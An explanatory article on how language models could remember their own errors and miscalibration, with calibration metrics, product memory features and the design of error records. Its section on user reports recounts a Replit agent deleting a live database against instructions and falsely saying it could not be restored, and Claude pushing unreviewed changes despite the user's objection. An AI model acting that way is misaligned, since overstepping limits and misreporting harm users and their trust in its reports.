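# Persistent memory of a language model's own errors and miscalibration

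## What it means for a model to know its own errors

A language model can attach a confidence figure to an answer, such as 90%. Suppose a model is right only 75% of the time when it gives that figure. Someone who relies on those answers will be wrong one time in four, instead of the one in ten that 90% implies. A few users may point out wrong answers, but those corrections don't carry over to the next conversation, where the model still gives 90% and is wrong just as often.

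Persistent memory of a model's own errors is any arrangement that carries evidence of those errors, and of how confident the model was when it made them, into later use. The vocabulary for describing it comes partly from the statistics of forecasting and partly from the psychology of how people judge their own knowledge.

### Why closing a session erases what happened in it

A model's weights are the numerical parameters, often many billions of them, that are set in training. Ordinary use doesn't change them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) therefore describes a model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and keeps nothing for the next call. Any information specific to a call has to be in the prompt. The context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time, holds the user's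 messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents, and any saved notes that the surrounding software loads.

A chat feels continuous because the software sends the model the conversation so far with every new message. If a user points out a mistake, the model reads the correction before its next reply, which may well be better. But the improvement comes only from having the correction in that text. The software stops sending the text when the session (one conversation or one task run) ends, so the correction is lost unless something outside the model saved it.

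No information passes between sessions that run at the same time, either. In 2024 some users complained that the model Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog that the model is a static file and that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same copy. This is evidence against a decline, but it also means that every copy has the same weaknesses. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is meant to guide the model's conduct, gives this as one reason for the model to be cautious about acting on its own judgement, since errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

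### What a memory can be about

Many products now save notes between sessions in a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model that later sessions can read. These notes can be about the user ("She prefers metric units"), the task ("The test suite fails unless the database is running"), or the model itself ("On questions about the number of days between two dates, this model is wrong most of the time and states 80% confidence"). One way to tell them apart is to consider which would still be true if another model replaced this one. The notes on metric units and the database would be, but the note on dates would have to be removed or at least rechecked.

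Little research on memory for AI agents (systems in which a model uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal) concerns the model itself. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, divides stored facts into those about the user, such as identity, preferences and commitments, and those about the environment, such as documents, available resources and even the capabilities of other agents. It has no class for facts about the agent's own reliability. The closest category is "experiential" memory, which an agent builds from its past successes and failures, but the survey describes its contents as solutions, workflows and skills for doing tasks, not records of how often the agent gets them wrong.

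Software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the probabilities the model computes, so the same question can get a right answer in one session and a wrong one in the next. A single error of this sort is a poor guide to the next question and isn't worth remembering. It is more useful to remember a failure mode, which is a kind of error that a model makes repeatedly under recognisable conditions. Knowing the conditions helps only if they can be recognised before anyone grades the answer. For example, "wrong when a count of days crosses the end of February" meets this requirement, but "wrong on hard questions" does not unless something marks a question as hard in advance.

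An error record, a stored account of a model's own past errors, can take two forms. An outcome log lists predictions or answers, the stated confidence in each, and whether each proved right. A lesson note is a rule or warning in prose, drawn from one or more past attempts, such as "Count days with a calculator; do not estimate." Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between memories that keep past episodes nearly raw, as concrete evidence, and memories that distil them into general strategies. A lesson note is short, and a model can apply it at once. Lesson notes can be derived from an outcome log, but a note such as "be careful with dates" doesn't record how often the model failed or how confident it was.

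### Measuring misplaced confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures need only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The verdict comes from a grader, which may be an automatic test, a person, a later event or another model. The confidence may be the probability the model computes for its own words, a figure it writes out, or something a reader infers from hedging and refusals. These can disagree, so a record has to use the same one throughout. The example below uses the written figure, which is what a user sees.

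A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, not of any single answer. It also differs from accuracy. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it still gets three in ten answers wrong.

Here is an invented outcome log of ten answers. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0.

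| Answer | Subject | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geography | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | Chemistry | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | Law | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | Dates | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | Geography | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | Dates | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | Dates | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 8 | Dates | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | Law | 0.5 | right | 0.25 |
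| 10 | Chemistry | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The model gets three of its four answers right at 0.9 confidence, a gap of 0.15; two of four at 0.7, a gap of 0.20; and one of two at 0.5, which leaves no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE can depend on how answers are grouped, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a group. No group here is underconfident, so putting all ten answers in one group still gives 0.14, the difference between the average confidence of 0.74 and the accuracy of 0.60.

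The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 2.50 / 10 = 0.25, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If the true chance of being right is p and the model gives q, the expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only (q − p)² depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The model that gives 90% and is right 75% of the time has an expected score of 0.21 on those answers. Giving 75% instead would lower it to about 0.19.

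Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The log has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer does in 5, and the two tie in 8. The AUROC is (11 + 8/2) / 24 = 0.625, a little better than chance (0.5) and far from perfect (1).

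None of these measures is enough by itself. A model could state 0.6, its overall accuracy, on every answer and reach an ECE of zero without showing which answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports all three measures together for this reason. AUROC can't detect when every confidence is too high or too low by the same amount, because such a shift doesn't change the ranking. The next table applies the measures to the same ten answers with different confidences.

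| Confidence attached to each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy at that stated level (0.75, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy on that subject (dates 0.25, all others 0.83) | 0 | 0.158 | 0.792 |

The model's own figures contain some information, but their Brier score is worse than that of the uninformative constant. Replacing each stated level with the accuracy observed at that level repairs the calibration. The AUROC does not change, because the correction adjusts right and wrong 90% answers equally. Only the last row, which uses the subject column, separates right from wrong answers better than the model's own figures do. Knowing that "90% means 75%" is therefore a different kind of self-knowledge from knowing a failure mode, and the two improve different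 metrics. The corrected rows look better than they should because their rates come from the same answers they are scored on, and a dependable rate needs many more than ten graded answers.

### Where the knowledge can sit

Knowledge that a model is bad at dates could be stored in any of four places. The model's weights change only when the developer trains it further and releases the result. The context window changes whenever the user, the surrounding software or the model adds text, and is cleared when the session ends. A memory store changes when the model or the software writes, edits or deletes an entry for use in later sessions. The developer's documentation, such as a model card or behaviour guidelines, changes when staff revise it after testing the model or studying its use.

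These places differ in who can inspect their contents. A person can read a text store, trace a decision back to an entry and correct that entry, as Hu and colleagues note, whereas knowledge in the weights is implicit, though the model can apply it broadly without looking anything up. The developer can see the most. Anthropic justifies its guidelines for Claude partly on the grounds that it sees patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal, and it expects some of those guidelines to help Claude "calibrate its responses in specialized domains". But documentation affects the model only if someone trains the model on it or loads it into the context window. Documentation may also omit calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports and model cards of nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude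 Sonnet 4.6, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Monitoring and control

A model can have knowledge of its errors without using it. The standard account of this distinction comes from the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divided thinking into an object-level, which carries out a task, and a meta-level, which represents that process. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object-level. In control, it uses what it has to start, continue or stop an activity at the object-level. A student learning vocabulary monitors when she judges how well she knows a word, and exercises control when she uses that judgment to decide to move on to the next one.

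The judgement may be wrong, and Nelson and Narens allowed for this in their method. The two psychologists proposed treating people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument. Early astronomers took what they saw through a telescope as a true picture of the sky, but a specialist in optics may study the telescope itself to find out where its image is accurate and where it distorts. An outcome log can be used to study a model's stated confidence in the same way, by checking how often the model was right when it reported 90% confidence.

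They also separated retrospective monitoring, such as confidence in an answer already given, from prospective monitoring, which concerns answers still to come. An error record is meant to let a model use grades on its past answers to predict how well it will do on future ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, use "metacognitive knowledge" to mean a lasting awareness of one's own abilities, as distinct from a passing sense of confidence during a particular task. They add that papers on language models often use "metacognition" loosely, for little more than having a model review and revise its output. A model can do that within a session and keep nothing from it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when someone requests it. In a fresh session without an error record, the model can base such a prediction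 only on its weights and the contents of its context window.

Monitoring and control can also occur separately. Nelson and Narens sketched a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An error record is in that position if a model reads it but does not act on it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes the reverse case, control without monitoring, in which a system applies the same policy to right and wrong answers. A model that adds the same warning to every reply behaves this way, and so does the constant 0.6 in the table above.

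A model with a known weakness can also exercise control without lowering its stated confidence, by declining to answer, asking a clarifying question, looking something up or running a tool. The sensible choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. More knowledge will not settle an ambiguous question, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining in that case. When the model lacks knowledge that exists elsewhere, they recommend retrieval or further training. For the dates in the example, running a few lines of code to count the days would help more than cutting the stated confidence to 25%.

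## What deployed AI products remember, and what they do not

The main AI assistants all have some memory that outlasts a session. These memories mostly hold information about the user. The few memory systems that can hold lessons about errors store them as prose, without a count of how often the model was right.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry over

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a redesign in 2026, describes a weakness of that list: the model added to it only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that selects what to keep from past chats. The redesign builds the whole memory on that process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". Anthropic also uses the name for its own form of consolidation, which means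 rewriting stored notes between sessions to merge, correct or shorten them.

The Claude app used to summarise chats after they ended. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has written short notes by topic during the chat, so if a user mentions a changed deadline, the next session already has it. The app includes these notes in the text it sends the model before every reply, as Gonzalez explains in *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing* (2026).

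Users of Google's Gemini can type facts into a settings page or ask the app to save them during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also refer to past chats. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says the memory setting is on by default.

| Product | What it can carry over | Who starts a write | When the model reads it | Scope |
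|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | The user or ChatGPT | When it seems likely to improve the reply | One account, with an option to keep a project separate |
| Claude app | Notes by topic; past chats through a search | The user or Claude | Notes in every chat; past chats when the model searches them | One account, plus a memory for each project |
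| Gemini | Saved information, past chats | The user, for saved information | When it seems relevant to the prompt | One account |

The entries for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and those for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google describes the relevance check in Gemini. An employer with a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can turn memory off for all staff, but while memory is on, each employee's account has its own notes.

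According to Anthropic, Claude's notes usually cover the user's role and projects, the people and places in the user's life, and preferences about communication, technology and code. A 2026 study at the Max Planck Institute by Dash and colleagues, summarised by Gonzalez, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 users. ChatGPT had written 96% of them on its own initiative, and about half contained insights into the user's psychology, such as wishes, intentions and emotions. People who volunteer their data may not be typical users.

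OpenAI also judges ChatGPT's memory by how well it serves the user. The company tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and stays accurate as time passes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. The scores also show how often ChatGPT fails, which in 2026 was still about one recall test in six. OpenAI published the figures, but neither its announcement nor its help page describes giving them to ChatGPT.

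If a user corrects ChatGPT's count of the days left on her lease, ChatGPT may save a note that she wants dates checked, and may check them for her next week. It won't have the correction when someone else asks the same kind of question an hour later. Her chat could eventually affect other people's sessions through training, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting permits it. That training would change a future model's weights but leave no entry that anyone could look up.

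### Following one lesson through Anthropic's developer tools

Software developers have tools with more room for lessons about errors, and Anthropic documents three in detail. To compare what they can do, suppose a session has just produced the lesson "Count days with a calculator; do not estimate."

The memory tool is for developers who build their own software on Claude. Anthropic launched it in September 2025 with Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which reports a 39% gain on an internal test when the tool works together with a feature that clears old material from the context window. The tool gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder. Anthropic's *Memory tool* sets out what happens in a session:

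1. The developer switches the tool on, which adds an instruction to the prompt to look in the folder before doing anything else.
2. The model issues a command to view the folder. The developer's software carries it out and returns a list of files.
3. The model opens the files that look relevant. In Anthropic's example, a request for help with a customer's ticket leads it to a file of customer service guidelines.
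4. While working, the model records "status / progress / thoughts" in the folder, in case it loses the contents of its context window.

The note on dates therefore survives if the model writes it to a file, and the model can use it in a later session if the file's name leads it to open the file. The developer controls the storage and decides whether the folder is for one user, one project or a whole company. The files can hold any text, including a table of answers, confidences and outcomes. But the automatic instruction doesn't call for one, and the tool can't check entries, so the accuracy of a count such as "wrong on 9 of 12 date questions" depends on the model's own record-keeping.

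Anthropic's advice for long software projects comes a little closer to an outcome log. The first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features, and later sessions may mark a feature complete only after an end-to-end test. The checklist preserves the test results after a session ends, but it shows only whether each feature works, not how many times the model wrongly believed it was finished.

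Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a memory of this kind, on by default. It keeps a folder for each code repository on the programmer's machine, containing an index file called MEMORY.md and a separate file for each memory. Anthropic describes four kinds of notes: facts about the user, ongoing work on the project, pointers to outside information, and feedback, which means "corrections you give Claude and approaches you confirm". The note on dates would go under feedback if it came from a user's correction.

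At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25KB of the memory index, whichever comes first. With one line per memory, the loaded part can list about 200 memories at most. The model sees the full text of a memory only if it opens the file. If a write takes the index over the limit, the write still succeeds, but the software returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index, because the next session will not load the excess. The folder also stays on one machine and is tied to one repository, so a colleague working on the same code doesn't get the memories, and neither does the same programmer in a different repository. Subagents, which a session can use for part of a task, also start without them unless they begin as a copy of the conversation.

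Anthropic has narrowed what Claude Code saves. In June 2026, its documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* listed "debugging insights" among the saved contents. By September, the documentation stated that Claude skips anything it can derive from the code, including debugging fixes. This is sensible for a project notebook, since the repaired code is there to read, but it loses evidence needed for an error record. The repaired code doesn't show that the model got it wrong at first, or how sure it was at the time.

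The remaining feedback notes depend on someone noticing the error, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Twelve corrections about dates might come from 15 attempts or from 1,500, and only a log that includes the successes would show which. Anthropic documents fields for a note's kind and when Claude last wrote it, but mentions none for stated confidence, the outcome, or which model made the mistake. After a model upgrade, the note alone would not show whether the warning still applies.

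Programmers can also write lessons themselves, in a file called CLAUDE.md that Claude Code loads in full unless it is extremely large. Anthropic suggests adding to it when "Claude makes the same mistake a second time", and a company can install a shared version on all its programmers' machines. Both kinds of memory are text that the model takes into account but may not follow. Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model does. A hook is a command that the software itself runs at a fixed point, such as before every use of a tool.

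Lessons can spread furthest in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* includes "prior mistakes" in what a memory store can carry between sessions. A developer can attach up to eight stores when a session starts. Each store appears to the agent as a folder, with a short description in the prompt, and can hold 2,000 text files of up to 100 kB. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that a company can share one read-only store across its agents and give each user a separate store that the agents can write to. If someone puts the note on dates in the shared store, agents can read it in every later session that has the store attached.

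According to Anthropic's technical reference, an attached store must belong to the caller's own organisation and workspace, so agents cannot share a store across customers. If two companies' agents miscount days in the same way, each company has to discover the error separately. An entry in a store consists of a file path and free text, such as the documentation's example "Always use tabs, not spaces." The service keeps every earlier version of an entry, so a developer can trace how a warning changed, but not how often the model made the error before or after someone wrote the warning.

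Consolidation could in principle turn scattered errors into knowledge of a failure mode. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a research preview that takes a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, leaving the original unchanged. The process receives no separate list of grades, so it has to infer from the transcripts which attempts failed, and it can do so reliably only where they include a test result or a user's correction. Developers can also instruct it on what to keep. Anthropic's sample instruction is to focus on coding-style preferences and "ignore one-off debugging notes", which would suit many teams but would discard much of the information an error record needs.

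### Whether any product keeps a graded record

Outcomes, a feature of Managed Agents that scores an agent's work against a rubric, comes closest to an exception. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives two examples. Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, scores each draft against editorial principles and the user's voice, both taken from memory, and returns only the drafts that pass. Wisedocs uses internal guidelines to grade its agent's document checks. In both cases, a grader examines the work before a user sees it, so it can catch errors that no user would have reported.

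In the Spiral example, the score determines whether a draft goes out. To build an error record from such scores, a developer would have to save each one with the task type and the confidence the model stated beforehand, then load the totals into later sessions. Anthropic's tools allow this, but the developer would have to design it.

Another possible exception is a customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement of memory stores. The customer's agents verify documents and use memory to "identify and remember common issues", which reportedly made verification 30% faster. It is unclear from the quotation whether the issues are faults in the documents or mistakes by the agents. Only notes on the agents' mistakes would be knowledge about the model, and even those would need counts to be a graded record.

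In their published material on memory in these products, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe no ready-made feature that logs a model's answers with their stated confidence and outcomes, calculates error rates for different kinds of question, and shows those rates to the model in later sessions. The products can keep lessons about a project and prose notes about past mistakes, and a developer can build a scored record for one organisation. None of the three companies describes a record that pools scores across its customers, although all of a company's customers use the same few models and would benefit from the same warnings.

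This conclusion doesn't cover Microsoft's Copilot products. It also doesn't rule out undocumented practices, such as a company testing its model privately and adding a warning about dates to the instructions that every session loads.

### Calibration figures in the reports on new models

A developer's documentation could also record what is known about a model's errors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, surveyed the technical reports on major models released since GPT-4. They found that the GPT-4 report of 2023 included calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence, but that none of the later reports on their list gives any calibration metric. The list covers ten companies and includes models from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5, Claude 3 to Claude 4.6, and Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the reports give accuracy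 on tests such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but none compares it with the model's confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration figures in their smaller survey, which covered some of the same documents. The agreement makes it less likely that either team missed something in those documents, but it adds less evidence than a separate sample would.

The survey predates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it can't show whether the reports on those or other later models resumed reporting calibration. It also omits GPT-4.5, which was released within the period it covers. It is therefore safer to say "none of the reports surveyed" than "no model since GPT-4".

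A company may have measured calibration even if its report gives no figure. The paper's main text states that no later major release has "explicitly evaluated calibration", but the survey in its appendix shows only that the reports contain no such metrics. OpenAI has published measurements elsewhere. Its 2024 SimpleQA study, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues cite, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model tested.

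Bringing back the calibration curves would fill only part of the gap, because a curve doesn't identify failure modes, and a correction based on the tested questions may not hold for the questions users ask.

### What users report

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on social media that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, despite instructions to make no changes. The Register and other outlets reported the incident. The agent also confidently told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, an error he discovered only when he tried the restore function and it worked. This one incident does not show how common such errors are. Measuring that would require logging many statements about what an agent can undo and checking each against the result.

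*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives a longer account of working with Claude. Meiklejohn was building an app for music fans, in which a process checked every minute whether a concert should switch to "live". Claude's code expected dates in one format and the database software supplied another, so the process failed silently for 24 hours. After a hurried repair, Claude wrote a companion process with the same mistake, and in the same change undid the repair to the original. Another fix followed eight minutes later, but it left part of the emergency patch in one of the two processes. That process failed again, and Meiklejohn noticed days later, when no concert had gone live automatically for two days. He says the bug happened five times, but his account numbers the occurrences only up to four.

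Meiklejohn presents the case as one of lessons saved and then ignored ("The notes accumulate. The behavior doesn't change."), but his chronology doesn't fully support this. He describes no saved lesson about the date format that Claude could have consulted before any of the recurrences. After the date bug, he himself added a rule to CLAUDE.md to verify how code runs and not just how it reads, but by his account this was after the fix that left the faulty remnant behind.

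In a later incident in the same account, Claude merged a fix without waiting for the automatic tests, and Meiklejohn objected. Claude then pushed another change straight to the main version of the code without review, as had happened during the hurried repairs to the concert process. It had saved no note about that earlier episode, and wrote a rule against such pushes only after this one. This failure to record a lesson is a different problem from the push itself, which Claude made with Meiklejohn's objection to a similar shortcut already in its context window.

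Meiklejohn also says that Claude's memory has prevented zero mistakes, but he could not have observed that number, because a note that works leaves no incident to count. The length of his CLAUDE.md file may explain some of what he saw. It had grown to over 500 lines, and Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 because the model is less likely to follow longer files. For the date bug, he eventually added four tests that put a concert into a real database and check that its status changes. Unlike a note, these tests can catch the mistake whether or not the model remembers it.

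The developer theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that letting agents search transcripts of their past sessions did not improve their work on software tasks and may have made it worse. The finding comes from many months of use at a company that makes tools for agents. The agents already had detailed commit messages, descriptions of earlier changes and documentation, and were instructed to consult them. The developer suggests that the agents had already written down whatever was worth keeping, so searches mostly returned what they had left out.

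The post gives no task counts or scores. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding goes against its own earlier view, since it had built a product around session transcripts. A bigger limitation here is that transcripts aren't graded for correctness. If an agent wrongly declares a task finished, the transcript includes that claim, and a later reader has no sign that it was wrong unless a test or a person exposed the error before the session ended. The result is evidence against storing everything, but it doesn't show whether a short list of checked outcomes would help.

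The same company has bots that review each week's work and propose changes to its agents' standing instructions. Staff accept fewer than 20% of the proposals, and theahura concludes that the rest would have made the model worse. But staff can also reject a proposal because it is redundant or too minor. The company would need to run the same tasks with and without the rejected changes to find out whether they would have done harm.

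## What an error record must contain to be useful

None of the products above includes a graded record of the model's errors, so a developer who wants one has to build it. The table shows the seven steps of that process for a model that answers questions about dates.

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The model states its confidence, say 90%, before anyone knows the outcome | The record can show how often the model is wrong, but not whether it is overconfident |
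| Log | The software saves the question, the answer, the confidence and the model version | The evidence disappears when the session ends |
| Grade | A test, a person or a later event shows whether the answer was right | The record shows what the model believed, but not whether it was true |
| Group | The software files the answer under a task type, such as date arithmetic | Good results on geography hide bad ones on dates |
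| Retrieve | When a new date question arrives, the software puts the figures for dates in the context window | The record exists but has no effect on the answer |
| Adjust | The model lowers its confidence to 75%, or runs code to count the days | The model reads about its weakness and carries on as before |
| Expire | The software gives less weight to old entries, especially those from earlier model versions | The record keeps correcting errors that the model no longer makes |

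The log has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, and each entry should show why someone checked the answer, because the answers users complain about are not typical.

Models don't always give a usable confidence figure when asked. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to add one to each action in a simulated online shop. Before training, the model used the requested format in only 8% of samples, and the software filled in a default confidence of 50% for the rest. It is better for an error record to leave the field empty in such cases, because a default would look like the model's own judgement.

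### How many graded answers it takes

An error record must contain enough answers to distinguish miscalibration from chance. Suppose the model states 90% confidence on date questions and is right 75% of the time. The standard error of an observed proportion, which measures how far it typically falls from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n answers. With p = 0.75, the 15-point gap equals two standard errors when 0.15 = 2 × 0.433/√n, which gives n ≈ 33. Smaller gaps require far more answers. If the model is right 87% of the time, the same calculation gives n ≈ 500.

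These figures are minimums. With 33 answers, a true gap of 15 points will be measured as smaller than that about half the time. Detecting the gap at two standard errors in 80% of samples requires about 67 answers.

A record also needs enough graded answers for each kind of question. Ten task types and three confidence levels make 30 groups, which together need about 1,000 graded answers to show 15-point gaps and about 15,000 to show 3-point gaps. Someone who asks ten gradable questions a week would need two years to collect 1,000 answers and 29 years to collect 15,000, even if the questions were spread evenly across the groups. In practice they are spread unevenly, so rare types take longer. If one question in 50 is about dates, collecting 33 graded answers on dates takes more than three years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling answers from many users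 would provide enough data but somewhat reduce privacy.

With so few answers, the record should include a range as well as a rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that ranges based on the standard error are unreliable for small samples. If a model gets its first five answers right, the estimated standard error is zero, which implies certainty. Even with 100 simulated answers, ranges meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

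One recommended method uses the Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is. It starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each right answer adds 1 to the first number, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. If a model gets 25 answers right and 8 wrong when it states 90% confidence, the result is Beta(26, 9), with a mean of 26/35, or 74%. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of being between about 59% and 87%, and only about a 0.5% probability of being 90% or more. The model is almost certainly overconfident, but the right correction could be from 3 to 31 points.

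For a new task type, a record can also start from the model's stated confidence and adjust the estimate as evidence comes in. If the model states 90%, the record can start from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90% and counts for as much as ten answers. Three right answers and one wrong one turn it into Beta(12, 2), which lowers the estimate only to 86%, while 25 right and 8 wrong would lower it from 90% to 79%.

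The uncertainty matters most when software acts on the estimate. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a message. Software can let such a model decide alone when its confidence is above a threshold chosen to deliver a promised accuracy. When they picked the threshold from the observed accuracy alone, accuracy fell short of the promised level in 147 of 190 evaluations. Picking the threshold that looks best favours one that did well in the sample by chance. A stricter statistical method called Learn then Test delivered the promised accuracy in all 190.

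A third rule accepts a threshold only if the low end of the Beta range meets the target. In 128 of the evaluations it let the model decide more cases than Learn then Test did, but it lacks that method's guarantee. Such a cautious rule also needs a lot of data, since a model starting from Beta(1, 1) has to get 58 answers right in a row before there is a 95% probability that its accuracy is at least 95%.

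### Calibration without better discrimination

The simplest adjustment applies the same rule to every confidence. Temperature scaling, a common choice, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%, which is the right correction for this model. A confidence of 70% becomes 60%, and 50% stays the same.

Any rule that always maps a higher confidence to a higher one leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so AUROC does not change either.

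*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a standard split of the Brier score that shows how much such a rule can achieve. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy at that level. The refinement part is the variance of the outcomes among answers with the same stated confidence. In the ten-answer log in the first section, the calibration part is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.025 and the refinement part is 0.225, for a Brier score of 0.250. Relabelling the confidence levels can remove at most the 0.025. Sorting the same answers by subject brought the score down to 0.158.

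*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same limit in six general-purpose models that had to decide whether to flag content as unsafe. Fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the decisions or the ranking of the answers. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 92% of the harmful items but also 85% of the benign ones. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones.

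A record can group answers by the model's decision, but not by whether the content is really harmful, because that is still unknown when the model answers. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, Llama's rates imply that it is right about 52% of the time when it flags something and 66% when it doesn't. Software can look up the matching figure as soon as the model has decided.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every listed group, even where groups overlap. For example, a question about dates in Portuguese would count towards both dates and Portuguese. Language can matter a great deal. Brom and Weigang used English text to set a threshold meant to guarantee 95% accuracy for the commercial model Jev, but accuracy reached that level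 in only 8 of 51 other locales. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors. But every extra way of dividing the answers leaves fewer in each group.

### What forecasting theory guarantees

Mathematicians have studied how well a forecaster can do if it remembers outcomes and assumes nothing about the world. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes the usual set-up as a game. In each round the forecaster states a probability while an opponent decides whether the event happens, and both know the full history. The calibration error is the difference between the expected and actual number of events at each stated probability, added up over all of them. If 40 events are forecast at 90% and 30 happen, the forecasts at 90% add 36 − 30 = 6 to the error.

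An opponent who controls the outcomes can always beat a forecaster that follows a fixed rule. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that the opponent only has to make the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, and prevent it otherwise. Events forecast at 60%, for example, then never happen.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing partly at random, even if the opponent knows the method and the history but not the forecaster's next pick. One way is to find two neighbouring probabilities, such as 60% and 70%, where past events happened too often at the lower one and too rarely at the higher one. The forecaster picks between them with odds that make the expected change in error almost the same whether or not the event happens. The average error per round then shrinks towards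 zero for any sequence of events.

Average calibration error shrinks slowly as outcomes accumulate. The classical bound on the total error after T rounds grows as T^(2/3), so halving the bound on the average error takes eight times as many rounds. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent from about 0.667 to 0.663. Ignoring constants, that improves the bound by about 5% after a million rounds.

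Forecasts calibrated in this way can still be uninformative, like the constant 0.6 in the first section. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a single answer, and it covers a task type such as dates only if the forecaster keeps a separate record for that type.

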